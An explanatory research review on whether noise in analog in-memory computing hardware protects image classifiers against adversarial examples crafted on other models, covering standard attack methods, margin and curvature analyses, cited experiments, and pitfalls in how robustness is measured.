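# Whether hardware noise at inference protects a model against adversarial examples crafted on other models

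## The question and the background it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. An attacker without access to the target model can often craft an example on a different model that still works on the target. Engineers are building chips that run neural networks more efficiently by giving up exact arithmetic, and several research groups have suggested that the resulting errors make adversarial examples fail. Whether the errors also protect against examples crafted on another model is a narrower question, and most of the reported gains are not direct evidence about it.

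### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier f that receives an image x, stored as d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each of K classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose that the answer for x is correct, and call the correct class y. In the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, another image x′ is an adversarial example for x if

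> argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y,  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,  and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

In other words, the classifier errs on x′, which is a valid image no further than ε from x. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the distance p determines what it limits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual choices of distance. Under L∞, every pixel may change by up to ε. L₂ is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little, and L₀ counts the altered pixels. Researchers often write an L∞ budget as a fraction of 255 because an 8-bit pixel has 256 levels, so a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel move by up to four levels. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

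Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each number in a photograph by 0.007, which for GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet classifies the original as a panda and the altered copy, which looks the same, as a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this result.

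Goodfellow and his co-authors explain such failures as the sum of many small changes. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so at ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by about 1,000 times m.

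By definition, an image is adversarial only for a given f. If f changes, because someone retrains the model or because the chip running it computes slightly different sums, the same x′ may become harmless.

### How attackers find them

Five methods of searching for adversarial examples recur in the work on noisy hardware. They differ in what they need from the model and in how far they move an image past the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer switches from one class to another. The distance matters because a small change in the arithmetic can switch the answer back when an example lies just past the boundary.

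The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the oldest of the five and the cheapest. It computes

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and J for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel the full ε in that direction. One backward pass through the network suffices. The method does not look for the boundary at all, so the image may land well beyond it or fall short.

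Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step with a smaller stride α and recomputes the gradient each time:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back inside it after each PGD step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat PGD as a search for the highest loss L within the budget, with FGSM as the one-step case, and they restart it from many random points near the original image. Because the goal is the highest loss, the search continues after the label has changed, so PGD tends to push images deep into the wrong class if the budget allows.

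Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their attack also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

> ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),  with g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The Zᵢ are the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The function g falls as the logit for class t rises relative to the highest other logit, and a search finds the smallest weight c on g that still produces a successful attack. The constant κ sets the margin by which t's logit must exceed the others. At κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner normally used, g stops falling once t draws level, so the adversarial example sits almost on the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes it further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that high-κ examples transfer between models more often, and they recommend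 using them to test a defence with attacks crafted on another model. A paper that reports "the Carlini-Wagner attack" without giving κ therefore omits the parameter that matters most for transfer.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also uses gradients to seek a minimal change. For a linear two-class classifier, f(x) = wᵀx + b, this change can be computed exactly, because the boundary is a flat plane and the shortest step to it is the perpendicular −f(x)w/‖w‖². Real networks are curved, so DeepFool approximates the network by a linear one at the current point, takes the shortest step to that plane, and repeats until the label changes. In practice the procedure often converges to a point on the boundary itself, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the image just past it.

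Square Attack searches by trial and error, using only the classifier's scores and no gradients. The L∞ version, which can change each pixel value by at most ε, starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε and −ε to the image. In each round, it changes the colours inside a randomly placed square and queries the classifier again. It keeps the change only if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink as the search continues. Nearly every pixel stays at the ε limit throughout, but the search stops at the first misclassification. An adversarial example can therefore be as far from the original image as ε allows and still be only just across the decision boundary.

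### What the attacker has to know

Adversarial examples crafted on one model often fool other models too. Goodfellow and his co-authors recount the early finding that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, frequently misclassify the same altered image. There is no agreed explanation. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) count at least ten theories in *RobustBlack*, including that models trained for the same task draw similar decision boundaries and that their gradients point in similar directions. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that examples may transfer poorly even between models of the same architecture when only one has been trained against adversarial examples.

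This tendency to transfer makes the surrogate attack possible. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model for the same task, crafts examples on it with full access to its weights and gradients, and submits them to the target model. Wang and co-authors describe a strict version in which the attacker cannot access the target's parameters or gradients, gets no replies to test queries, and optimises the perturbation on the surrogate alone. Mądry and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the target's rough architecture and training data, which is enough to build a close imitation.

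In a white-box attack, the other extreme, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all require.

A query attack doesn't need the target's weights, but the attacker must be able to send inputs to the target and see its outputs. Square Attack needs the score of every class, while decision-based attacks need only the final label. Query attacks overlap with surrogate attacks, since an attacker can use the target's outputs to train a surrogate or adjust a set of surrogates.

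Researchers call both surrogate and query attacks "black-box", but noise in the target affects the two differently. For example, *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) lists both a PGD attack based on an ensemble of models and the Square Attack, a query attack, under that heading. (NVM is non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.) In the ensemble attack, the attacker finishes the examples before running them on the noisy hardware. In a query attack, noise corrupts the replies the attacker uses to guide the search, so the attack may fail because the attacker never found a good example. Noise hinders the attacker in that case, but the failure is not evidence about whether examples crafted on other models transfer to the noisy hardware.

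### Noise during inference

Inference is the stage at which a trained model answers. Most of the computation is multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector of inputs x. A conventional digital chip gets the same result every time. Analog in-memory computing, the technology behind much of the research on this question, does the multiplication inside the memory. The weights are electrical conductances at the crossings of a grid of wires, the inputs are voltages, and the total current on each output wire is one entry of the product Wx. This avoids moving weights between memory and processor, but it makes the result approximate. A digital circuit leaves a gap between the voltages that mean 0 and 1, so small disturbances don't change the result. *Improving the robustness of analog deep neural networks* explains that analog circuits have no such gap, so heat, electrical interference, manufacturing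 variation and imprecise programming all affect the result.

Engineers call any such departure from the exact result a non-ideality. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, point out that the non-idealities of these chips are often random or nonlinear. A nonlinear distortion can be perfectly repeatable, so non-idealities are not always random. Chip designers see them all as a nuisance, and the industry is trying to remove them, including any that might protect a model. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) survey ways to suppress them in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*.

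For an attacker the important distinction is whether an error repeats. The phase-change memory chip of Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, has both sorts in the same cells. Phase-change memory stores a value as the conductance of a small piece of material, and nobody can set that conductance perfectly. The chip misses the intended value by a little when it is programmed, and the miss stays. This is a fixed deviation. Afterwards the conductance also flickers, through slow electrical fluctuations and sudden jumps between levels, so that each multiplication uses slightly different weights. This is fresh noise. Leaving aside errors that arise at the output, the chip computes on its t-th pass

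> yₜ = (W + D + Nₜ) x,

with D drawn once and Nₜ drawn again every time.

Give the chip the same image a hundred times. If only D is present, the hundred answers agree, and what the attacker faces is an ordinary deterministic network whose weights are a little off. If Nₜ is present, the answers scatter, and an image near the boundary may receive different labels on different passes. Averaging many passes removes most of the scatter but leaves D untouched. A fixed deviation can also belong to a design instead of a single chip: if every copy of a circuit contains the same simplified multiplier, every copy makes the same mistakes. (Slow drift of the stored conductances falls somewhere in between, since it is nearly constant over a second and not over a month.)

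Many training procedures also use noise. Hardware-aware training adds simulated errors while the model learns, so that the finished weights tolerate an imprecise chip. Lammie and co-authors cite earlier work in which such training alone made models harder to attack. That benefit is in the weights, so it would remain if the model ran on an exact processor. The effect of noise at inference is therefore the difference in robustness between the noisy target and its noise-free copy, which runs the same weights on exact digital hardware.

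An attacker may or may not know about the hardware's noise. A noise-unaware attack assumes that the target computes exactly, and usually runs PGD on the noise-free copy and submits the results to the chip. A noise-aware attack accounts for the errors, for example by using a statistical model or a sample of them. A hardware-in-the-loop attack uses outputs from the noisy hardware, or from a simulation of it, while crafting the adversarial examples.

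### What "transfers across models" can mean

The main question is whether hardware noise at inference protects a target model against adversarial examples crafted on an independently trained surrogate. The two models have different weights and perhaps different architectures, and the attacker has worked only with the surrogate. This is easily confused with an attack crafted on a noise-free copy of the target, where the hardware changes but the weights stay the same. Noise may well have different effects in the two cases, because an example that still works on a different model does not depend on one exact set of weights.

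Claims that a defence works "across models" often concern whether the same source of noise helps many architectures, rather than whether it stops attacks crafted on other models. Lammie and colleagues address the first question by following their image classifier with a simulation of RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters. A researcher could repeat such a test on fifty architectures and still learn nothing about the second question if each attack were crafted on a copy of its target. Breadth still matters to the main question, because a result from one small image network is of little use if the noise behaves differently in other networks.

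Transfer between devices is a separate question. An attacker could buy one noisy chip, craft examples on it, and use them against another chip of the same make that runs the same weights. Lammie and co-authors argue that such examples are specific to the chip they were crafted on, and so of little use for attacking many chips at once. Only a chip's fixed deviation could make them specific to it. Fresh noise differs between two passes on one chip just as it does between two chips, so an example that works reliably despite fresh noise on the first chip has no reason to fail on the second because of it. If examples do transfer, a purchased chip is an excellent surrogate and the target's noise is hardly a secret. If they do not, slight differences between chips are enough to break an attack tuned to one of them, but examples crafted on an independently trained surrogate were never tuned that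 finely to the target.

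## How inference noise can undo a transferred adversarial example

Most of the ways noise can help or harm occur even in a two-class classifier with a flat decision boundary, which is simple enough to work out by hand. The calculations below are illustrations. They are not based on any particular chip, and several of their assumptions do not hold for deep networks.

### Fresh noise at a flat boundary

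Let the target compute a single score, wᵀx + b, which is positive when the answer is right. After an attacker has altered the image, let m be the score without noise, also called the margin. If m is negative, the attack fools the noise-free copy. Now suppose the hardware adds a random error to the score at every pass, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noisy target is right whenever m plus the error is above zero, which has probability

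> P(correct) = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With σ = 1, an example that barely fooled the noise-free copy (m = −0.2) is classified correctly on 42% of passes, compared with 2% for an example at m = −2. Noise can also help the attacker, since an attack that failed without noise at m = +0.5 succeeds on 31% of passes. In this model, noise therefore mainly changes the outcome for examples near the decision boundary. An example that fooled the noise-free copy is always classified correctly less than half the time, because Φ(m/σ) is below one half for every negative m. Stronger noise only brings that probability closer to one half, and it pushes more unaltered images across the boundary into the wrong class.

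The sign of the robustness gain therefore depends on how many attacked images lie just to either side of the boundary. If p(m) is the density of their margins on the noise-free copy, then

> gain = ∫₀^∞ Φ(−u/σ) · [p(−u) − p(u)] du.

The bracket compares attacks that succeeded by a distance u with attacks that failed by the same distance. On the model that DeepFool attacks, nearly every image ends with a margin just below zero, which is the best case for noise. If the margins are instead spread evenly across the boundary, noise causes as many misclassifications as it corrects, so the gain is zero.

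In the flat model, a majority vote over many passes removes the protection that noise gives. With m = −0.2, one pass is right 42% of the time, but the majority of 101 passes is right only about 5% of the time, and with more passes the vote settles on the noise-free answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021), a paper on attacking classifiers with random outputs, makes the more general point that a majority vote over unlimited queries turns any such classifier into a deterministic one. Chip operators still have a good reason to vote, because voting recovers clean accuracy lost to noise. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, simulated analog noise as strong as the signal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. With networks trained to tolerate noise, a vote over 20 passes raised clean accuracy from 66.9% to 89.1%.

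If each weight in a single linear layer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of the average weight, and the pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, then for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, σ is about 0.8% of the amount by which a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255 can lower the score. The ratio is this small because random errors mostly cancel across 150,000 inputs, while the attacker's changes all add up. Noise in a single linear layer therefore gives very little protection. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reaches a related conclusion about noise in the input, that near a locally flat boundary in many dimensions, random noise is very unlikely to reveal an adversarial weakness. A deep network can accumulate errors over many layers, so its noise may be much larger relative to its margins.

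### Errors that repeat

Now suppose that the chip computes with weights w + Δ, where Δ is a fixed deviation. An attacker who knows w but not Δ changes the input by −ε·sign(w). On exact hardware this lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. On the chip it lowers the margin by

> ε(‖w‖₁ + Δ·sign(w)).

If the deviation has mean zero, so does the second term, and the attack is on average exactly as strong on the chip as on the noise-free copy. Its strength also varies little from chip to chip, since with the 10% errors and the image size used above, the second term has a standard deviation of about 0.03% of the first. The same argument applies to an attack crafted on a surrogate. If the surrogate's weights are v, the attack lowers the margin on the chip by ε(w·sign(v) + Δ·sign(v)), and the Δ term again averages to zero.

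The deviation shifts the whole score by Δ·x′ for an attacked image x′, like a single draw of the noise from the earlier calculation that then stays fixed. For an image at m = −0.2 and σ = 1, 42% of chips would give the correct answer, and voting over repeated runs on one chip would not change its answer. A systematic error doesn't help either. If a circuit shrinks the weights and b by 5%, the attack's effect and the original margin both shrink by 5%, so the classification stays the same.

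A fixed deviation can still look protective if the noise-unaware attack is compared with a noise-aware one on the same chip. An attacker who has measured the chip can lower the margin by ε‖w + Δ‖₁, which is at least as much as the noise-unaware attack lowers it. But the noise-unaware attack is, on average, no weaker on the chip than on the noise-free copy.

### What a deep network adds

Apart from attacks that barely succeed, then, a flat boundary leaves noise with almost nothing to undo. If noise protects a deep network by more than that, something else must be responsible, and curvature is the obvious candidate. Suppose that an adversarial example sits in a small pocket of the wrong class, surrounded by the right one. Most random steps from that point lead out of the pocket. If F is the margin as a function of the input and the noise adds variance s² to each input value, the average margin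 is approximately

> m + ½ s² · tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at the adversarial example and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. At the bottom of a pocket this sum is positive, so noise raises the average margin. If it raises it above zero, the target can be right more than half the time and a majority vote can preserve the correct answer. The same expansion works for noise in the weights, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. It also works in reverse: a clean image in a narrow pocket of the correct class loses margin. The formula is only schematic for networks built from piecewise linear units, whose curvature is concentrated in the creases between flat pieces.

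*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) interprets the success of defences based on random perturbation as a sign that adversarial examples are fragile, since a little noise can overwhelm the attacker's carefully placed changes. But it notes that attackers can aim further past the decision boundary. Noise can also make a model misclassify clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors and adversarial errors come from the same underlying phenomenon.

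The most direct evidence that curvature matters on analog hardware concerns unaltered images. In a short paper at the DATE 2026 conference on electronic design, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, asked which images an analog chip gets wrong. For each image they estimated

> curv(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓL(x + hvᵢ, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂,

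where each vᵢ is a random vector of +1s and −1s, h = 0.001 and n = 10. The quantity is large when a tiny step changes the gradient of the loss a lot. They then ran two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, in AIHWKit, IBM's simulator of analog hardware, with coarse 9-bit output conversion, small errors in the weights, and the programming noise, read noise and drift of phase-change memory. They programmed the weights once, without retraining or correction, and counted the images that the exact network classified correctly and the analog one did not.

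| Network and image set | Failures, lowest-curvature tenth | Failures, highest-curvature tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 26.45% | 56.62% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 73.69% | 94.93% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 41.48% | 69.45% |
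| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 97.76% | 99.3% |

The order is the same in all eight cases. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the failure rate also rises steadily with curvature under each type of error separately. The ImageNet results add little, because the simulated chip fails on most images of every kind. If adversarial examples also tend to lie where curvature is high, analog errors should change their labels more often than the labels of clean images. But Sharma and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, and their failures are correct labels that became wrong, whereas a defence needs wrong labels to become correct. Their high-curvature images were also often blurred, partly hidden or seen from unusual angles, so many of them may have failed because their margins were small.

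Saturation may also protect the model, because an analog output has a maximum. If an attack drives a unit from 0.9 to 1.4 times that maximum, the output on the chip rises only from 0.9 to 1, a fifth of the intended change. An attacker using the noise-free copy would not see this cap. Whether the cap helps depends on whether the attack uses the range above it more than clean images do.

The fixed-deviation argument rests on the assumption that Δ does not depend on the input. But some circuit errors grow with the current in the circuit, so the altered image produces a different error from the original. That difference can raise or lower the correct class's margin. If it raises the margin, it counteracts the attack on every pass. The physics does not guarantee this, so only measurements can show whether it happens.

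### Why examples transfer: gradient alignment

To see what noise does to a surrogate attack, one first needs to know why the attack works on the target at all. An early analysis by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, starts from the gradients. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image and ĝ that of the surrogate. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, an attack of length ε along ĝ raises the target's loss by ε·ĝᵀg/‖ĝ‖, while the best white-box attack of that length would raise it by ε‖g‖. The ratio between them is

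> R = ĝᵀg / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If R = 0.3, the surrogate attack gets 30% of the effect of the white-box attack for the same budget.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target and a different 5,900 for the surrogate. Attacks crafted on better-aligned surrogates came closer to the error rate of a white-box attack. Attacks transferred about as well from surrogates trained on a fifth of the data as from those trained on all of it. On average, attacks transferred best from simple surrogates trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model smooth. The researchers attribute this to a loss surface that varies less from one training set to another. Experiments on detecting Android malware confirmed the main findings.

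Adding an independent random vector to the target's gradient g widens the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient, but it also makes the target's gradient longer. The two effects cancel, so the average of ĝᵀ(g + noise) is still ĝᵀg. Noise therefore does not protect the target by turning its gradient away from the surrogate's. This is another form of the fixed-deviation result.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out the geometry for networks that are random by design. They considered an attack δ crafted with one set of random draws and used against another. For linear scores the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class c, the distance to the boundary in the direction of δ is longer than δ itself. That distance is

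> (f_y − f_c) / (‖∇(f_y − f_c)‖ · cos α),

where f_y and f_c are the scores of the correct and the wrong class and α is the angle between δ and the steepest route to class c. If the angle is 90° or more, the attack never reaches that class. A wide margin, a small gradient and a large angle all protect the target. In a test on small images of clothing, this condition predicted the measured adversarial accuracy well for short attacks. Their version for smooth, curved networks guarantees much less, and at larger budgets it guaranteed almost nothing.

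Their experiments also show the cancellation. On CIFAR-10, a network with random dropout (switching off random units at each pass) had an adversarial accuracy of 42.6% with one pass at inference and 42.8% with an average of 100. Averaging narrowed the angle but shortened the gradient to match. This cancellation does not occur on the attacker's side. If the attacker's own gradient is noisy, part of the perturbation budget goes in a random direction, and attacks in their tests became stronger when the attacker averaged over more draws. An attacker who uses an exact surrogate has no noise in the gradient, so to first order the protection that Däubener and Fischer describe does not apply to surrogate attacks or to attacks crafted on a noise-free copy. Inference noise can still undo a transferred example through thin margins and curvature.

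### Iterative attacks and overfitting

An iterative attack can exploit small irregularities in the loss surface that exist only for the exact weights of the model it is crafted on. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, describes a family of methods for preventing it by smoothing the attacker's gradients across neighbouring pixels or successive steps.

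In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested a defence that resizes and pads each image at random before classification. They crafted attacks on an unmodified Inception-v3 classifier, then switched on the random layers without changing the weights. Accuracy rose from 0% to 98.3% under DeepFool and from 0% to 96.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only from 33.0% to 52.4% under FGSM with the largest budget they tried. They concluded that the iterative attacks transferred poorly because they were overfitted to the undefended network.

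Thin margins would explain much of the same pattern, since DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are both minimal-change attacks. The FGSM results help separate margins from overfitting, because a single step has little chance to overfit. As the FGSM budget rose from 2 to 5 to 10, accuracy without the defence was nearly constant, at 33.2%, 31.1% and 33.0%. Accuracy with the defence fell from 65.1% to 54.5% to 52.4%, so larger perturbations were harder to undo. However, thin margins alone cannot explain rescue rates near 100%, because the rate in the flat model cannot exceed half. Either the adversarial region was a small pocket, or resizing shifted the scores systematically. Resizing also alters the whole image in a structured way, so these figures cannot be used to predict the effect of circuit noise.

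Examples that overfit the surrogate tend to fail on an independently trained target even without noise, so the ones left for noise to undo are mainly the sturdier ones. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates to see how much the random initial weights matter. About 80% of the examples either succeeded on the target with both surrogates or failed with both. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on the image and the target, although two surrogates will often agree by chance if most examples fail or most succeed.

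Later papers differ on which surrogates produce the most transferable examples. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that stopping a surrogate's training early makes its examples transfer better, and that a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure is not the worst case for the defender. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a slightly robust surrogate produced more transferable examples in most cases. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transfer, using nine attacks and surrogates sampled from 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. A defender who tests only one surrogate may therefore have chosen a weak one.

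### What this predicts for surrogate attacks

In the flat model, an attacker who crafts an example on the noise-free copy controls its margin on the target. When the attacker uses a surrogate, the margin also depends on how the surrogate differs from the target. Suppose that this difference gives the margins on the target a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, three times that of the hardware noise (σ = 1). The value 3 is arbitrary, but differences between models should usually be larger than the errors of a chip that still classifies well.

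| Where the attack was crafted | Margins on the target | Correct without noise | Correct with noise | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free copy | all at −0.2 | 0% | 42.07% | 42.07 points |
| Surrogate | average −0.2 | 47.34% | 47.48% | 0.14 points |
| Noise-free copy | all at −2 | 0% | 2.28% | 2.28 points |
| Surrogate | average −2 | 25.25% | 26.35% | 1.10 points |

In the second row, the attacker aimed only just past the boundary. The examples that fool the target lie 2.5 units past it on average, because they are the ones for which the difference between the models happened to favour the attacker. Most are therefore too far past the boundary for noise to correct. Noise makes the target classify roughly one in ten of them correctly, but it also makes the target misclassify about as many of the images on which the attack had failed. If the adversarial examples lay on the correct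 side of the target's boundary on average, as they may well do when the gradients align poorly, noise would reduce adversarial accuracy.

Noise should help less against surrogate attacks than against attacks from a noise-free copy, and gains of tens of points should appear only with the copy. Very strong attacks can reverse this order, though both gains are then tiny. If an attack on the copy reaches a margin of −5, noise adds almost nothing. The same attack from a surrogate might reach only −2.5, and noise would then add about one point. Curvature could produce larger gains than the flat model allows, but the pockets that produce those gains are less likely to survive transfer between models.

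Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) provide a partial check in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, where they tried to detect adversarial examples by altering the network. They made 500 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each in effect a different fixed deviation, and counted how often an image's label changed. When they replaced 0.7% of the weights with random values, labels changed for 4.1% of normal images, 53.7% of DeepFool examples and 27.7% of FGSM examples crafted on the target, and 18.3% of FGSM examples crafted on a substitute model. This order fits the prediction, and they give the same explanation, that most adversarial examples lie near the boundary. But in the equivalent test on handwritten digits, with 5% of the weights replaced, the rates were almost the same for FGSM examples from the target (55.0%) and from the substitute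 (53.4%). The CIFAR-10 substitute was also poor, with an accuracy below 50%, and a changed label is not necessarily the correct one.

Qin and Vucinic ran a test much closer to the main question. They crafted PGD examples on one network and tested them on a separately trained network of a different depth, with simulated analog noise added after every matrix multiplication. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy was 66.52% without noise. It rose to 67.65% when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the signal, then fell to 63.39% at 40%. On handwritten digits, the largest gain was from 97.40% to 97.90%. Gains this small are consistent with the margin argument, though under the flat model with evenly spread margins, we would expect a slight loss at these accuracies. The experiment used only one pair of networks for each image set and did not include an attack crafted on a noise-free copy of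 the target network for comparison. All the networks were also adversarially trained, which may itself change how they respond to noise.

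## How transfer to a noisy model is measured

Qin and Vucinic found a gain of at most 1.13 points on CIFAR-10 for attacks crafted on another network. A gain that small can vanish or reverse depending on which images a researcher counts, how many times each image goes through the noisy hardware, and which model the attacker used to craft the attack.

### One test, several answers

Adversarial accuracy is the share of adversarial test inputs that a system classifies correctly. The robustness gain is the adversarial accuracy of the noisy target minus that of its noise-free copy, on the same adversarial inputs. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by a total that varies between papers. The transfer rate usually means the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

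Suppose a test uses 1,000 images, each in a clean and an adversarial version. The noise-free copy correctly classifies 920 clean images and 300 adversarial ones, while the noisy target correctly classifies 880 and 380. Over all 1,000 images, the robustness gain is 8 points. The gain is larger if we count only the images each model classified correctly when clean, because the noisy target has fewer of them. It still classifies 43.2% of those images correctly under attack (380 of 880), compared with 32.6% for the copy (300 of 920), a difference of 10.6 points.

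Other denominators need more detail. Suppose both systems classify the same 860 clean images correctly, and every image they classify correctly under attack is among those 860. Suppose also that noise corrects 110 of the copy's adversarial errors and turns 30 of its correct answers into errors.

| Images counted | Noise-free copy | Noisy target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30.0% | 38.0% | 8.0 points |
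| The 860 that both systems get right when clean | 34.9% | 44.2% | 9.3 points |
| Each system's own clean successes (920 and 880) | 32.6% | 43.2% | 10.6 points |
| The 620 that the copy gets right when clean and wrong under attack | 0% | 17.7% | 17.7 points |

The last row makes noise look most protective because it leaves out the 30 answers that noise spoiled. The noise-free copy scores zero by construction, so noise can only raise the score. An attack that fools the copy on every image also brings its score to zero, without any selection of images, which is one reason white-box attacks on the copy produce such large gains. A surrogate attack usually fails on some images, and noise can make some of those failed attacks succeed.

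The choice of denominator can even reverse which model looks more robust. A much noisier chip might classify 600 clean and 290 adversarial images correctly. Its adversarial accuracy is one point below that of the noise-free copy, yet it keeps 48.3% of its correct clean answers, against the copy's 32.6%. Noise tends to cause errors on images close to the decision boundary, which are also the easiest to attack. Dropping them from the noisy target's total makes the remaining images look well defended.

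Robustness gain has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores the cost to clean accuracy. In the first example the noise costs 4 points on clean images. If a share q of all inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy changes by

> 8q − 4(1 − q) points,

which is positive only when more than a third of the inputs are adversarial. Few systems are likely to face that many attacks, although one successful attack may do far more harm than one ordinary mistake.

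### Counting only what the system got right

Lammie and colleagues use an attack success rate that discards images the system gets wrong without any attack. Their procedure, which they call masking, has five steps:

1. Run the clean images through the system and record its answers.
2. Run the adversarial versions through the same system.
3. Compare the clean answers with the true labels, and discard every image that the system got wrong, together with its adversarial answer.
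4. Among the remaining images, count the adversarial answers that differ from the true label.
5. Add up these counts over all batches and divide by the number of remaining images.

In the invented test, this gives 67.4% for the noise-free copy and 56.8% for the noisy target. On the chip, Lammie and co-authors alternated each adversarial image with its clean version, so that slow drift in the stored conductances would affect both equally.

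They also computed the measure at successive stages of training to check whether it depends on a network's accuracy. The measure changed noticeably only when test accuracy was below 25%. However, an undertrained network and a noisy one may fail on different images, so this check does not rule out the selection effect described above.

Fresh noise causes another problem by making the mask random. If the noisy target classifies an image correctly on 60% of passes, whether or not an attacker has altered it, the image survives the mask in 60% of runs. In 40% of those runs, the adversarial pass is wrong, and the procedure records a successful attack even though the alteration had no effect. This makes noisy hardware look weaker than it is. A simple correction is to run the clean images a second time in place of the adversarial ones and report the success rate without an attack.

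Djilani and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the target's answer to the altered image differs from its answer to the original, even when the original answer was wrong. This is a sensible measure of disruption on exact hardware. On noisy hardware, however, a two-class target that is right on 80% of passes gives different answers in 32% of pairs of passes, again with no attack.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities uses only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so all systems are scored on the same images. With a noisy target, the researcher still has to decide what counts as correct, because the model may classify an image correctly once by luck. Requiring nine correct clean passes out of ten would be stricter but would exclude many images near the decision boundary, where noise has most of its effect.

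Wang and co-authors also report a normalised transfer rate, which divides the success rate of a surrogate attack by that of a white-box attack on the same target. This adjusts for some targets being hard to attack by any route, and it can reverse a ranking. In their tests on adversarially trained networks, PGD examples crafted on a Swin-B fooled a ConvNeXt-B on 2.2% of images, compared with 14.2% for white-box PGD, which gives a normalised rate of 15%. Examples crafted on a ResNet-50 fooled the Swin-B on 3.6%, compared with 32.4% for white-box PGD, which gives 11%. The measure can mislead on noisy hardware because, if noise spoils the attacker's gradients, the white-box rate falls and the normalised rate rises even though the surrogate attack is no more effective.

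### A target that changes its answer

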